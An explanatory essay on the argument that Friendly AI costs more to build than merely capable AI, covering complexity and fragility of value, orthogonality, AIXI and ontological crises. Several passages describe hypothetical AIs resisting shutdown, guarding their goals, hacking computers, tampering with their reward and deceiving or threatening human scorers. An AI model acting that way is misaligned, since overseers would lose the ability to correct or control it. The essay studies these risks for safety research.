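# Complex and fragile human values as a reason Friendly AI would cost more than capable AI

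## The claim and the ideas behind it

A very capable AI can run on a simple goal, but to also be good for people, it has to run on an accurate description of everything they care about, which is long and intricate. Supplying that description takes extra work that only careful developers will do, so a safe AI costs more to build than a merely powerful one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small San Francisco non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this argument between 2001 and the early 2010s. The Institute wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines clever enough to improve themselves would quickly far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman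 and colleagues (2010) thought a worldwide treaty against such machines would be hard to enforce, given the benefits and competitive advantages at stake. They instead promoted AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while the AI rewrites itself, which they called Friendly AI.

The claim that a Friendly AI would take more work than a merely capable one gave that programme its urgency. If a safe AI took no more work than any other, good intentions would be enough, and Yudkowsky thought good intentions were common and easy to have. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a bare list of his positions in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that the default outcome is an unfriendly AI built by researchers "with shallow insights", and that a Friendly one takes deep insight and extraordinary effort. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013)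 concluded that a careful project needs some advantage over its rivals, because a sloppier one could otherwise finish first.

Complexity was not always central to this argument. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length design document, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the content of human values only a very small part in the work. He thought respect for individual choice might be all that matters in friendliness, though he added that the AI would have to understand every factor in human ethics anyway. Yudkowsky (2004) returned to what such an AI should aim at in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. By 2010 he and his co-authors were calling people's ultimate values "extremely complicated", and a 2011 paper was titled "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures". In the short conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky called the problem solvable,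 though not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and build on them.

### The basic concepts

The Institute uses "Friendly AI", with a capital F, as a technical term for a very capable AI whose goals reliably lead to outcomes humans would judge good. Yudkowsky used the term for a set of outward behaviours and left the inner design open, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like human warmth. One of his examples is a traffic controller that sends cars down whichever side of the road actually leads to fewer accidents.

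An optimizer is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A chess program that searches for winning positions is a simple example. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) preferred to talk about optimization because the word "intelligence" has flattering associations. People tend to assume, for example, that a clever agent will also be honest, but the ability to achieve goals doesn't guarantee honesty.

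A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an optimizer can rank outcomes. For the chess program it might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The optimizer then scores each available action *a* by adding up, over all outcomes *o*, the probability of the outcome times its utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a program can play a bold move with a 50 per cent chance of winning, 30 of drawing and 20 of losing, or a cautious move with a 40 per cent chance of winning and 60 of drawing. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the bold move scores 0.65 and the cautious one 0.70, so the program plays the cautious move. If a loss is instead worth 1 and a win 0, the scores become 0.35 and 0.30, and the program plays the bold move. It is now trying to lose, although its forecasts are the same and its arithmetic is just as good.

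The forecasts do not determine which set of utilities the program should have. This is the intuition behind the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording, calling intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His examples include an artificial mind whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traced the point to David Hume, who in 1739 noticed the gap between saying how things are and how they ought to be. If a mind ranks a flourishing civilization above a heap of paperclips, reversing that ranking at the point where it entered the system would produce a different mind with an equally good picture of the world.

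Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which lets his thesis avoid many disputes in moral philosophy. Even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, he argued, an AI could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He allowed some minor exceptions. A very dim system may not have the memory for very complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

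The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, since one line of code prints them all. A million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list reproduces it. The complexity of a goal is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes its utility function.

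A short specification isn't necessarily usable, though. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an undated article on a reference site where Yudkowsky also wrote, describes an extreme case, a program that picks out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out rather like us. The program might be very short, but it would take far too much computation to run, and running it would be monstrous.

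### The argument in steps

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, complained in an October 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that he had not found the case for its fears laid out clearly anywhere. He had to assemble one himself from conversations and scattered online material. His version ends in human extinction. The narrower argument about cost runs like this:

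1. Intelligence does not fix goals. *(A claim about possible minds.)*
2. A simple goal is enough for an AI to be very capable. *(Engineering.)*
3. Human values are complex: even in idealized form they have no short specification. *(Values.)*
4. Human values are fragile: strongly optimizing a slightly wrong version of them destroys almost everything of value. *(Values, plus an assumption about how hard the AI optimizes.)*
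5. So a Friendly AI needs a long and nearly exact specification of human values. *(Follows from 1, 3 and 4.)*
6. Producing that specification does nothing for capability. *(Engineering.)*
7. So a Friendly AI costs more than the cheapest AI of equal capability. *(Engineering; follows from 2, 5 and 6.)*

The further claim that only careful developers will do the extra work that Friendly AI requires depends on a view about people's motives. MIRI expected careless projects to have an advantage too large for casual altruism to overcome.

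Fragility needs a premise of its own because a complex thing can be forgiving. If human values ran to a million lines but the first thousand secured most of the benefit, a developer could stop there and the extra cost would be trivial. Premise 4 rules out this cheap approximation. (Terminology varies here. MIRI lists complexity and fragility as two theses, while Arbital treats fragility as one component of complexity of value.)

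The argument depends heavily on premise 6. If work on values also made an AI more capable, developers with no interest in safety would do some of it for their own reasons, and friendliness would take less extra work. For the argument to hold, a Friendly AI must require work beyond everything a capable AI requires, and that work must do nothing for capability. *Creating Friendly AI* does not fit this requirement well. In it, Yudkowsky split the task into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (being able to learn what is right) and structure (wanting to learn it), and he held that only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI. He thought any AI intelligent enough to need friendliness would already have the general ability to learn. So from the start the Institute's own account made part of the work common to safe and unsafe projects.

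The list above leaves out two of MIRI's five theses. One is the intelligence explosion. The other is that almost any goal gives a powerful AI reason to gather matter and energy, which are useful for nearly everything. These two theses explain why an AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, which is a separate question from whether friendliness costs extra. Someone who rejects both could still accept that it does, but would see less reason to bear the cost.

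### Why orthogonality alone is not enough

The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could have any goal, does not by itself show that a good AI is hard to build. Suppose the right goal were as short as "make paperclips". Orthogonality would still hold, and a developer who left the goal to chance could still end up with a bad one, but a developer who knew the right goal could put it in about as easily as the paperclip goal. Arbital likewise notes that if an AI that pursues the good were scarcely more complex than one that maximizes diamonds, building a nice AI might not be especially hard. The difficulty comes from the complexity of value, a separate claim that could be false even if orthogonality is true.

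A reader's comment beneath the article complicates this. Even if every human were certain of wanting nothing but as much diamond as possible, the commenter wrote, we would still be nowhere near ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish. A goal that takes four words of English may take great care to specify. That seems right, but it makes both the simple goal and the good one harder to specify, and the argument depends on the difference in difficulty between them.

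The argument needs both claims, because the length of a description of good values matters only if intelligence does not bring those values with it. If it did, a sufficiently capable AI would arrive at all of them without anyone's help.

The claim also needs something stronger than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns logical possibility. Bostrom warned in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also remarked that an AI with a goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and he didn't argue for it. A claim about cost has to concern the AIs that people are likely to build. Goertzel thought it possible that broad real-world intelligence tends to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, and with it some reluctance to crush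 other minds, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. Such a tendency would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would lower the cost of Friendly AI.

Goertzel's second complaint was about a familiar Institute argument that a mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost never be friendly. The draft essay *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* opens with his objection that this is irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a random mind. He has a point about that argument, but the seven steps above don't involve picking a mind at random. They require only that a builder who wants an AI with good goals has to do something to give it those goals.

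### Three meanings of "costs more"

The conclusion in step 7 is vague because "cost" could mean how much information someone has to supply, how much research they have to do, or how long the work takes.

Complexity of value most directly affects how much information the AI needs. If the shortest description of human values is a million bits longer than the shortest description of a paperclip goal, the AI has to get a million extra bits from somewhere, though not necessarily from programmers. Arbital limits the thesis to an AI that is complete when its makers finish it and takes in no further data from people. The alternative is indirect specification (Bostrom calls it indirect normativity), which means telling an AI how to find out what humans value instead of listing the values. Yudkowsky was already insisting on this in 2008, with some exasperation at readers who thought he wanted programmers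 to write their favourite ideas into the machine. The AI still needs all the information, but it gets most of it by observing people, so the part that programmers write could be quite small.

The amount of information in that small part doesn't determine how much research it takes to find. Copying out a telephone directory supplies a lot of information without any research, and a one-page proof may take a century to find. In 2013 MIRI judged that the ideas needed for indirect normativity and stable self-improvement were still missing, since nobody could yet describe how to do either even with infinite computing power. MIRI also thought that keeping an AI's goals fixed through repeated self-modification was probably a bigger part of the extra difficulty than getting the goals right. If so, complexity and fragility account for only part of the extra research. A participant in a conversation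 about MIRI's strategy, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), gave a different reason to expect extra research. The participant thought that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of existing methods, and that someone who had safety in mind from the beginning would choose a very different architecture.

In a race, the extra time a careful project needs matters most, and that depends on more than the amount of extra research. If theorists finished their work on friendliness decades before anyone could build a powerful AI, the careful project might lose very little time by using it. Yudkowsky (2017) later made the most exact version of the time claim in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He compared a project that hurries where it can, but keeps a better than 25 per cent chance of success, with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same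 ideas about capability and similar computing power. He proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less, because it would need extra code and extra testing and would have to forgo the fastest way of doing some things. A project with a one-line goal would also need extra testing and slower methods if it could not recover from its first serious failure.

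## Why a powerful optimizer can run on a simple goal

The argument compares Friendly AI with a very capable AI whose goal took almost no work to write. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. In his story, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

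In the expected-utility formula, this AI's utility function is just a count: U(*o*) is the number of paperclips in outcome *o*. The hard parts are the forecasts, P(*o* | *a*), and the search through possible actions. To estimate how many paperclips will follow from buying a steelworks, the AI has to know about ore, wages and governments. It also has to compare that plan with others, including some that rely on technology nobody has invented. A stamp maximizer would need much the same knowledge. Bostrom traced a superintelligence's power to its planning ability and the technologies it could develop, neither of which is specific to paperclips.

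The forecasts also determine which means are worth using. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), someone gives penicillin to a sister with pneumonia because it raises her chance of living from 30 to 90 per cent. Penicillin has value here only as a means, so a person who came to believe that it causes pneumonia would stop giving it, even with the same utility function. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could run a mining company if it forecast that this would lead to more paperclips.

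### An ideal agent in one line

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out how little an ideal agent's definition has to contain. His agent, AIXI, learns about an unknown world and plans to get as much reward from it as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole definition as one equation:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

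AIXI lives through a series of cycles. In each one it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. The round brackets after each "max" and Σ hold the things it ranges over, and the other symbols are as follows:

- aₖ is the action in the current cycle, *k*, such as moving a limb.
- oₖ is the observation that follows, such as a camera image.
- rₖ is the reward that follows, a single number.
- *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life.
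- *q* is a computer program that represents one complete hypothesis about how the world turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards.
- U is a universal computer that runs *q* (here it does not stand for a utility function).
- ℓ(q) is the length of *q* in bits.
- Σ adds up over the possibilities, max takes the highest value, and arg max picks the action that yields it.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. AIXI considers only the programs that reproduce everything it has seen so far. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. AIXI uses these weights to average its total future reward over everything the world might do, assuming it will choose its best action at every later step. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

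The goal appears in the equation only as the reward, *r*. The equation doesn't compute the reward, which arrives from outside along with the camera image, so the same equation can be used for different goals. For a chess player, the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. For a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, Hutter suggested a mixture of the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, and rewards and punishments from a teacher.

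AIXI shows that learning and planning can be completely defined without saying what the agent is for, so it does not favour simple goals as such. If a perfectly wise judge handed out rewards for human flourishing, the equation would be no longer than it is for chess, because all the complexity would be in the judge. The agent might still manipulate or threaten the judge, a behaviour Hutter listed as one to consider. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses AIXI as one example of how a superintelligent agent could have an essentially arbitrary goal.

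No computer can run AIXI. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but in general nobody could tell when it had settled, so Hutter called AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm. A version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers is computable, but far too slow to use. By 2012 the strongest practical approximation had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. That was impressive for a single program, but far from superintelligence. Later theorists, including Hutter, found that AIXI explores too little to guarantee that it ends up with the best behaviour, and that with a bad choice of starting weights it can perform badly for ever.

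A perfect chess player can be defined briefly as one that follows every line of play to the end and chooses the best move, but that doesn't make it easy to build. AIXI shows that an ideal agent can be defined with very little information, but not how much research and computing a real one would take. The argument that Friendly AI would cost more still holds as long as the remaining work on learning, memory and search would be about the same whatever the goal.

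### Why a simple goal is no handicap

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop certain drives almost regardless of their goals, and that even an AI with a harmless goal would need careful design. On this view, a mind with one narrow goal could still learn a lot and look after itself, without being given separate drives like an animal's hunger, fear and curiosity.

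Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Extra computers would also help, so it has a reason to break into other people's. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a later version with a different goal would not play chess. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold the robot back for long. For example, if the designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the improved calculations.

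In a 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that some subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might not limit the resources an AI seeks. After making them, it could keep using spare resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so.

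The Institute used the thesis mainly to explain danger, but it also matters for cost. Programmers who want an AI to gather knowledge, guard its hardware and improve its methods do not have to write any of that into its goal, because a good enough planner will work out that these things help it reach the goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* argues that an agent that valued only its reproductive success would not need a separate value for eating to keep it from starving. It would eat as a means to reproducing, just as people open car doors to get into their cars without valuing open doors for their own sake.

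A simple goal may even take slightly fewer resources to run. Omohundro and Bostrom both noticed that an agent with a very large utility function might have a reason to delete the parts it did not expect to use, just to save storage.

The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom noted that better reasoning takes time and effort, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need it. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with primitive technology or strong competitors. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) presents an algorithm for a general AI that in the long run would not seek arbitrary power, and describes it as another exception. None of these exceptions involves an agent that is weaker because its goal is simple.

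A more serious limit is that the planner has to be good already. AIXI starts with almost no knowledge of the world, and Hutter expected an AIXI robot without a teacher to run out of battery. He thought its early training would need well-chosen lessons and rewards. He left open whether such an agent could learn self-preservation or would need some of it from the start, and whether it would need extra reward for curiosity. The designers of a real system, with limited computing power, may have to add some of these drives by hand, which would make its goal less simple than the paperclip story suggests. But the additions would probably be small compared with a full account of human values, and a developer who cared only about capability would make them anyway.

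### Why beliefs are supposed to be easier than goals

A capable AI needs an enormous number of accurate beliefs, probably far more than it would take to describe human values. So it is not obvious why an AI would acquire those beliefs as part of becoming capable, while giving it human values would take separate work.

Arbital argues that accurate belief has a compact core, made up of Occam's razor (preferring simpler hypotheses) and Bayesian updating (shifting confidence towards hypotheses that predicted the evidence well). AIXI uses both, giving more weight to shorter programs and discarding those that predict wrongly. According to Arbital, natural selection gave our ancestors enough of this core to work out where to find fruit and who was plotting against them, and their descendants used the same abilities to discover general relativity. On this view, values have no such core, so an AI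 that handles three moral problems well may fail a fourth that depends on something the first three didn't involve.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that an AI's wrong beliefs are corrected more reliably than its wrong goals. When an AI has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and "reality hits back". For example, a robot with a wall missing from its map will walk into the wall. But a robot with the wrong goal may predict correctly and carry out its plans, and still produce something nobody wanted. Training penalizes a wrong goal only when it leads to bad behaviour during training, and many different goals can produce equally good behaviour there. Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who invented contraception and flew to the Moon.

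The contrast between beliefs and goals seems real, but people can correct an AI's wrong goal if they notice it in time and the AI doesn't stop them. When someone scores an AI's actions, a bad score can help correct its goals, somewhat as a failed prediction helps correct its beliefs. *AGI Ruin* argues that human scorers make systematic errors, and that a powerful AI could also raise its score by deceiving or replacing them. These problems make human feedback much less trustworthy than a collision with a wall, but not worthless. Evidence can also correct an AI's beliefs about what people want, whether or not the AI acts on those beliefs.

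The core of accurate belief is also compact only in the ideal case. AIXI applies Occam's razor by weighing every possible program, and we don't know how much research it would take to find shortcuts that work on a real computer. But developers have strong reasons to do that research, and failed predictions will show them their mistakes. Failed predictions would not reveal a mistake in the AI's goal, such as a slightly wrong notion of what a paperclip is, whether the goal is simple or complicated.

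### The cost of a simple goal about the world

Suppose a developer wants an AI to make diamonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* uses this goal as its example because it seems to have an exact physical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any atom whose nucleus has six protons. The goal involves no human values. Yet the article describes designing a diamond maximizer as an unsolved problem, even for someone with unlimited computing power.

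Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses AIXI to explain why a powerful optimizer can run on a simple goal. AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs that predict its input. The best of them might contain an accurate model of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for finding diamonds in that model. The designer knows only what the program's output represents, such as the next image from a webcam. An AI with the goal of seeing diamonds on its webcam could put pictures of diamonds in front of the lens.

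One remedy is to allow only hypotheses that the designer understands. Arbital gives the example of a designer who knows about atoms but not about nuclei. The designer limits the AI to models made of indivisible atoms and defines diamond with a short rule that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Then the AI sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple world of that kind would produce. The simplest hypothesis it is still allowed is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. The AI therefore tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

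de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the general problem its name. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, a goal that refers to things in the old model may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms at all.

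De Blanc proposed a repair and tried it on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a way of translating between the two models so that each predicts the other's behaviour as well as possible. The translation, φ, gives for each new state *s* the probability that it corresponds to each old state *t*. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities:

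U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U_old(*t*)

The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore got a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, which is what most people would expect. But if the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5, even though nobody had chosen that preference. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

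New physics could cause such a crisis, but Arbital expects one much earlier, when an AI discovers a more efficient way to represent ordinary objects. The repair can also require a value judgement that physics can't settle. For example, an AI that learned about carbon before neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts.

Paperclips are even harder to specify, because they have no exact physical definition. Building a machine that maximized them would therefore be a considerable achievement in specifying goals, and a careless project would be unlikely to do it by accident. Such a project would more plausibly use a goal that refers to something the AI receives, such as a reward or a test score. de Blanc observed that AIXI avoids ontological crises this way, because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it learns about the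 world. According to *AGI Ruin*, nobody knows how to use rewards and training scores to point an AI reliably at anything beyond them.

These goals have a well-known defect. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its win counter can stop playing and change the number directly. He thought that a goal about what actually happens in the world would avoid this, but such goals are hard to specify. Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward, since an early death would deprive it of so much later reward. That would not deter an agent that could tamper with its reward and still live a long time. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey objected that reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, can only produce real-world agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not what people want from them.

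All of this is a reason not to give an AI reward as its goal, but it doesn't weaken the claim that a simple goal is enough for great capability. An agent that cares only about its reward can be an excellent planner, and it has good reasons to gather resources and stop anyone from cutting the reward off.

The fair comparison, then, is between a Friendly AI and a reward maximizer, and the Friendly AI would take more work to build for two separate reasons. Its goal has to refer to things in the world, as a diamond goal does, and human values take much longer to describe than diamonds. Complexity of value explains only the second reason. Arbital treats the diamond problem as proof that the difficulty is not just a matter of complexity, and a commenter on its article doubted that making diamonds is much easier than what people really care about. If the commenter is right, most of the extra work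 would remain even if human values could be described as briefly as diamonds.

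## Why human values were said to need a long specification

Even if most of the extra work in building a Friendly AI lies in pointing it at anything in the world at all, human values would add to that work if they take much longer to describe than diamonds do. People care about many things, but a short rule could lie behind them all, so to establish that the description must be long, supporters of complexity of value had to show that no such rule exists.

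### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagined someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother cannot get out of a burning building. This person owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and the pump keeps resetting time until that outcome happens. It can also favour some outcomes over others by resetting them less often. If it resets 99 per cent of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1 per cent of those in which it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, the new probability of an outcome *o* is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the pump lets it stand, where r(*o*) is the chance of a reset:

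P_new(*o*) ∝ P(*o*) × (1 − r(*o*))

The pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers set the pump to avoid almost any future in which someone presses it. A burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button.

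The obvious response is to keep adding conditions. In the story, the pump produces the first two outcomes below. The others come from Yudkowsky's discussion of what the user really wanted.

| The wish so far | An unwanted way to grant it |
|---|---|
| Get her far from the centre of the building | The building explodes and throws her out |
| … without scattering the building | She falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck |
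| … and alive | She survives with terrible burns |
| … and in good health | A giant purple monster seizes her and carries her out, which traumatizes her |
| … and untraumatized | A wormhole drops her on a desert island, away from everyone she knows |

A complete wish for a woman's rescue would also have to specify which losses are acceptable. Most people would accept the death of the family dog, though they would rather avoid it. It is less clear whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or whether it would matter that the murderer died trying to save her. They might also answer differently if she had only eighteen months to live. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe, because nobody can predict which values will turn out to matter.

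Whether the pump produces the explosion depends on how strongly it favours greater distances. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a firefighter carries the mother 100 metres away, and a one in ten million chance that an explosion throws her 1,000 metres. If the chance of letting an outcome stand rises in proportion to distance, the explosion gets ten times the weight but starts out a million times less likely, so the firefighter's rescue is still 100,000 times more likely. Only a much steeper rule would favour the explosion. The short wish is inadequate even under the proportional rule, because rescue workers quite often carry a body out of a building after a fire, and Yudkowsky's mock-legal version of the wish has to exclude that case too.

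A bigger gap in the story is that its endless list of exceptions could come from a short rule. Yudkowsky himself compared the patches to building an adding machine by typing in sums one at a time. That list would never be complete, yet the rule for addition is very short. He thought the user rejects the explosion by looking ahead and seeing a dead mother, without consulting any stored ban on explosions. If so, the patches are results of applying some underlying standard, and we can't infer its length from the number of patches.

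Yudkowsky held that the standard is finite but large, because people value many things that do not reduce to happiness or to having descendants. That is a separate claim, and it needs its own evidence. (In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the story is about how complicated a goal an AI would need to have, and not about whether an AI could understand it.)

### Frankena's list

The standard evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. As Arbital quotes it, the list has eighteen groups of items, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, power, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and good reputation, and it ends with "etc."

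The list might shrink if people want some of these things only as a means to others. Freedom, for example, might matter only because free people are happier. Arbital tests such a reduction by asking what a very powerful optimizer would do. An AI that cared only about happiness, and could make only small changes, might well give people a little more freedom. A much more powerful one would find more effective methods, such as producing a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness without giving them freedom. Anyone who thinks those brains are missing something without freedom must value it as more than a means to happiness.

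This is a good way to separate means from ends, but it relies on a judgement about the brains that not everybody shares. It also compares the items only with one another, so it could miss a principle that isn't on the list but underlies several of them. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, for instance, tried to reduce all human value to getting better at compressing sensory information. Arbital treats that attempt as a cautionary example.

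The list itself fits in a short paragraph, so any great length must come from explaining what its words mean. In Arbital's example, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer seems to add something the earlier ones did not imply. Arbital compares the task to writing by hand a rule that recognizes pictures of cats.

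Some of the complications people cite make values hard to pin down without making their specification long. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argued that the criteria for even an ordinary purchase multiply without limit. A buyer may care about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and the seller's welfare, and nobody knows how much weight each should have. If there are 24 criteria, the number he used as an example, and every pair interacts, there are 24 weights and 276 interactions, or 300 numbers. At ten bits each, they would fill 375 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Most of the length would have to come from defining criteria such as beauty and safety.

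Heylighen also concluded that nobody could ever specify a complete utility function, because interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate. This doesn't follow, since the rules of chess fit on a page even though they allow more possible games than any computer could evaluate.

Arbital has a more general argument that values are unlikely to have a short description. Most long strings of data cannot be compressed much, simply because there are not enough short programs to go round. A 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 such strings, but fewer than 2^7921 programs are at least ten bytes shorter. At most one string in 2^79 can therefore lose ten bytes. (Arbital's figure of fewer than 1 in 1,024 is true but far too cautious.)

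However, the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and much of what people study is not random. For example, centuries of planetary positions follow closely from a short law of gravity. The counting argument is relevant to human values only if they come from a great many separate accidents. The best reason to think they do is the way evolution produced them.

### A thousand shards of desire

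Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, roughly how many copies they leave, including copies in relatives. If human values had inherited this criterion, they might have had a short description. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why they did not inherit it. Nobody had an explicit concept of this kind of fitness before the twentieth century.

For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards. Such an animal could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring. But if fat tasted good, it only had to learn where to find some. Evolution attached rewards to immediate events that had usually led to more descendants, such as eating, building nests, forming alliances and having sex.

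When our ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. A human engineer might have replaced the whole reward system with one goal and a library of facts about how to achieve it. Evolution works by small changes, so it could not redesign the brain that way. Connecting planning to the existing rewards was a much smaller change. The essay calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". People went on wanting sugar, music, status and their children's company, whether or not these things still led to more descendants.

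Heylighen gave a similar account using the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors", meaning inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Different dangers and opportunities need different mechanisms.

This account is the strongest support for complexity of value, because it explains why human motives should be numerous and why no single purpose unites them. If it is right, we need evidence to conclude that human values are simple, which we might otherwise have assumed. But it doesn't establish how long a specification of them would be. "A thousand" is a figure of speech, and even a thousand separate drives, each described in 2,000 characters, would take only two megabytes. Another limitation is that the account explains what motivates people, which may differ from what they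 value. A compulsive gambler, for example, may wish to be rid of the brain features that explain the gambling.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm approached the question through moral philosophy. They imagined an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. They named it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master orders. It has immense power and takes every instruction literally. The authors thought a very powerful AI would resemble it in both respects, and they asked what would happen if it followed various well-known theories:

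- *Maximize pleasure.* The AI might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience. If the definition of pleasure refers to activity in the human brain, the AI could alter our brains so that lying on the ground feels as good as anything can.
- *Minimize suffering.* It could painlessly kill everyone.
- *Satisfy people's desires.* People have inconsistent desires that also conflict with those of others, so the AI might find it easier to rewire everyone to want nothing but to lie quietly on the ground.
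- *Follow rules.* Rules can conflict or fail to cover a case. "Do not harm humans" also needs definitions of "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain in the brain brings back the problems of defining pleasure.

These examples are persuasive against the short formulas they address. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they had not shown that every moral theory fails, and listed thirteen more types they had no room to examine. They also pointed out that more than two thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced a consensus. This is some evidence that no short, generally acceptable theory exists, since many able people have looked for one. But those people mostly wrote for readers who shared their common sense, and rarely tried to define their terms precisely enough for a machine.

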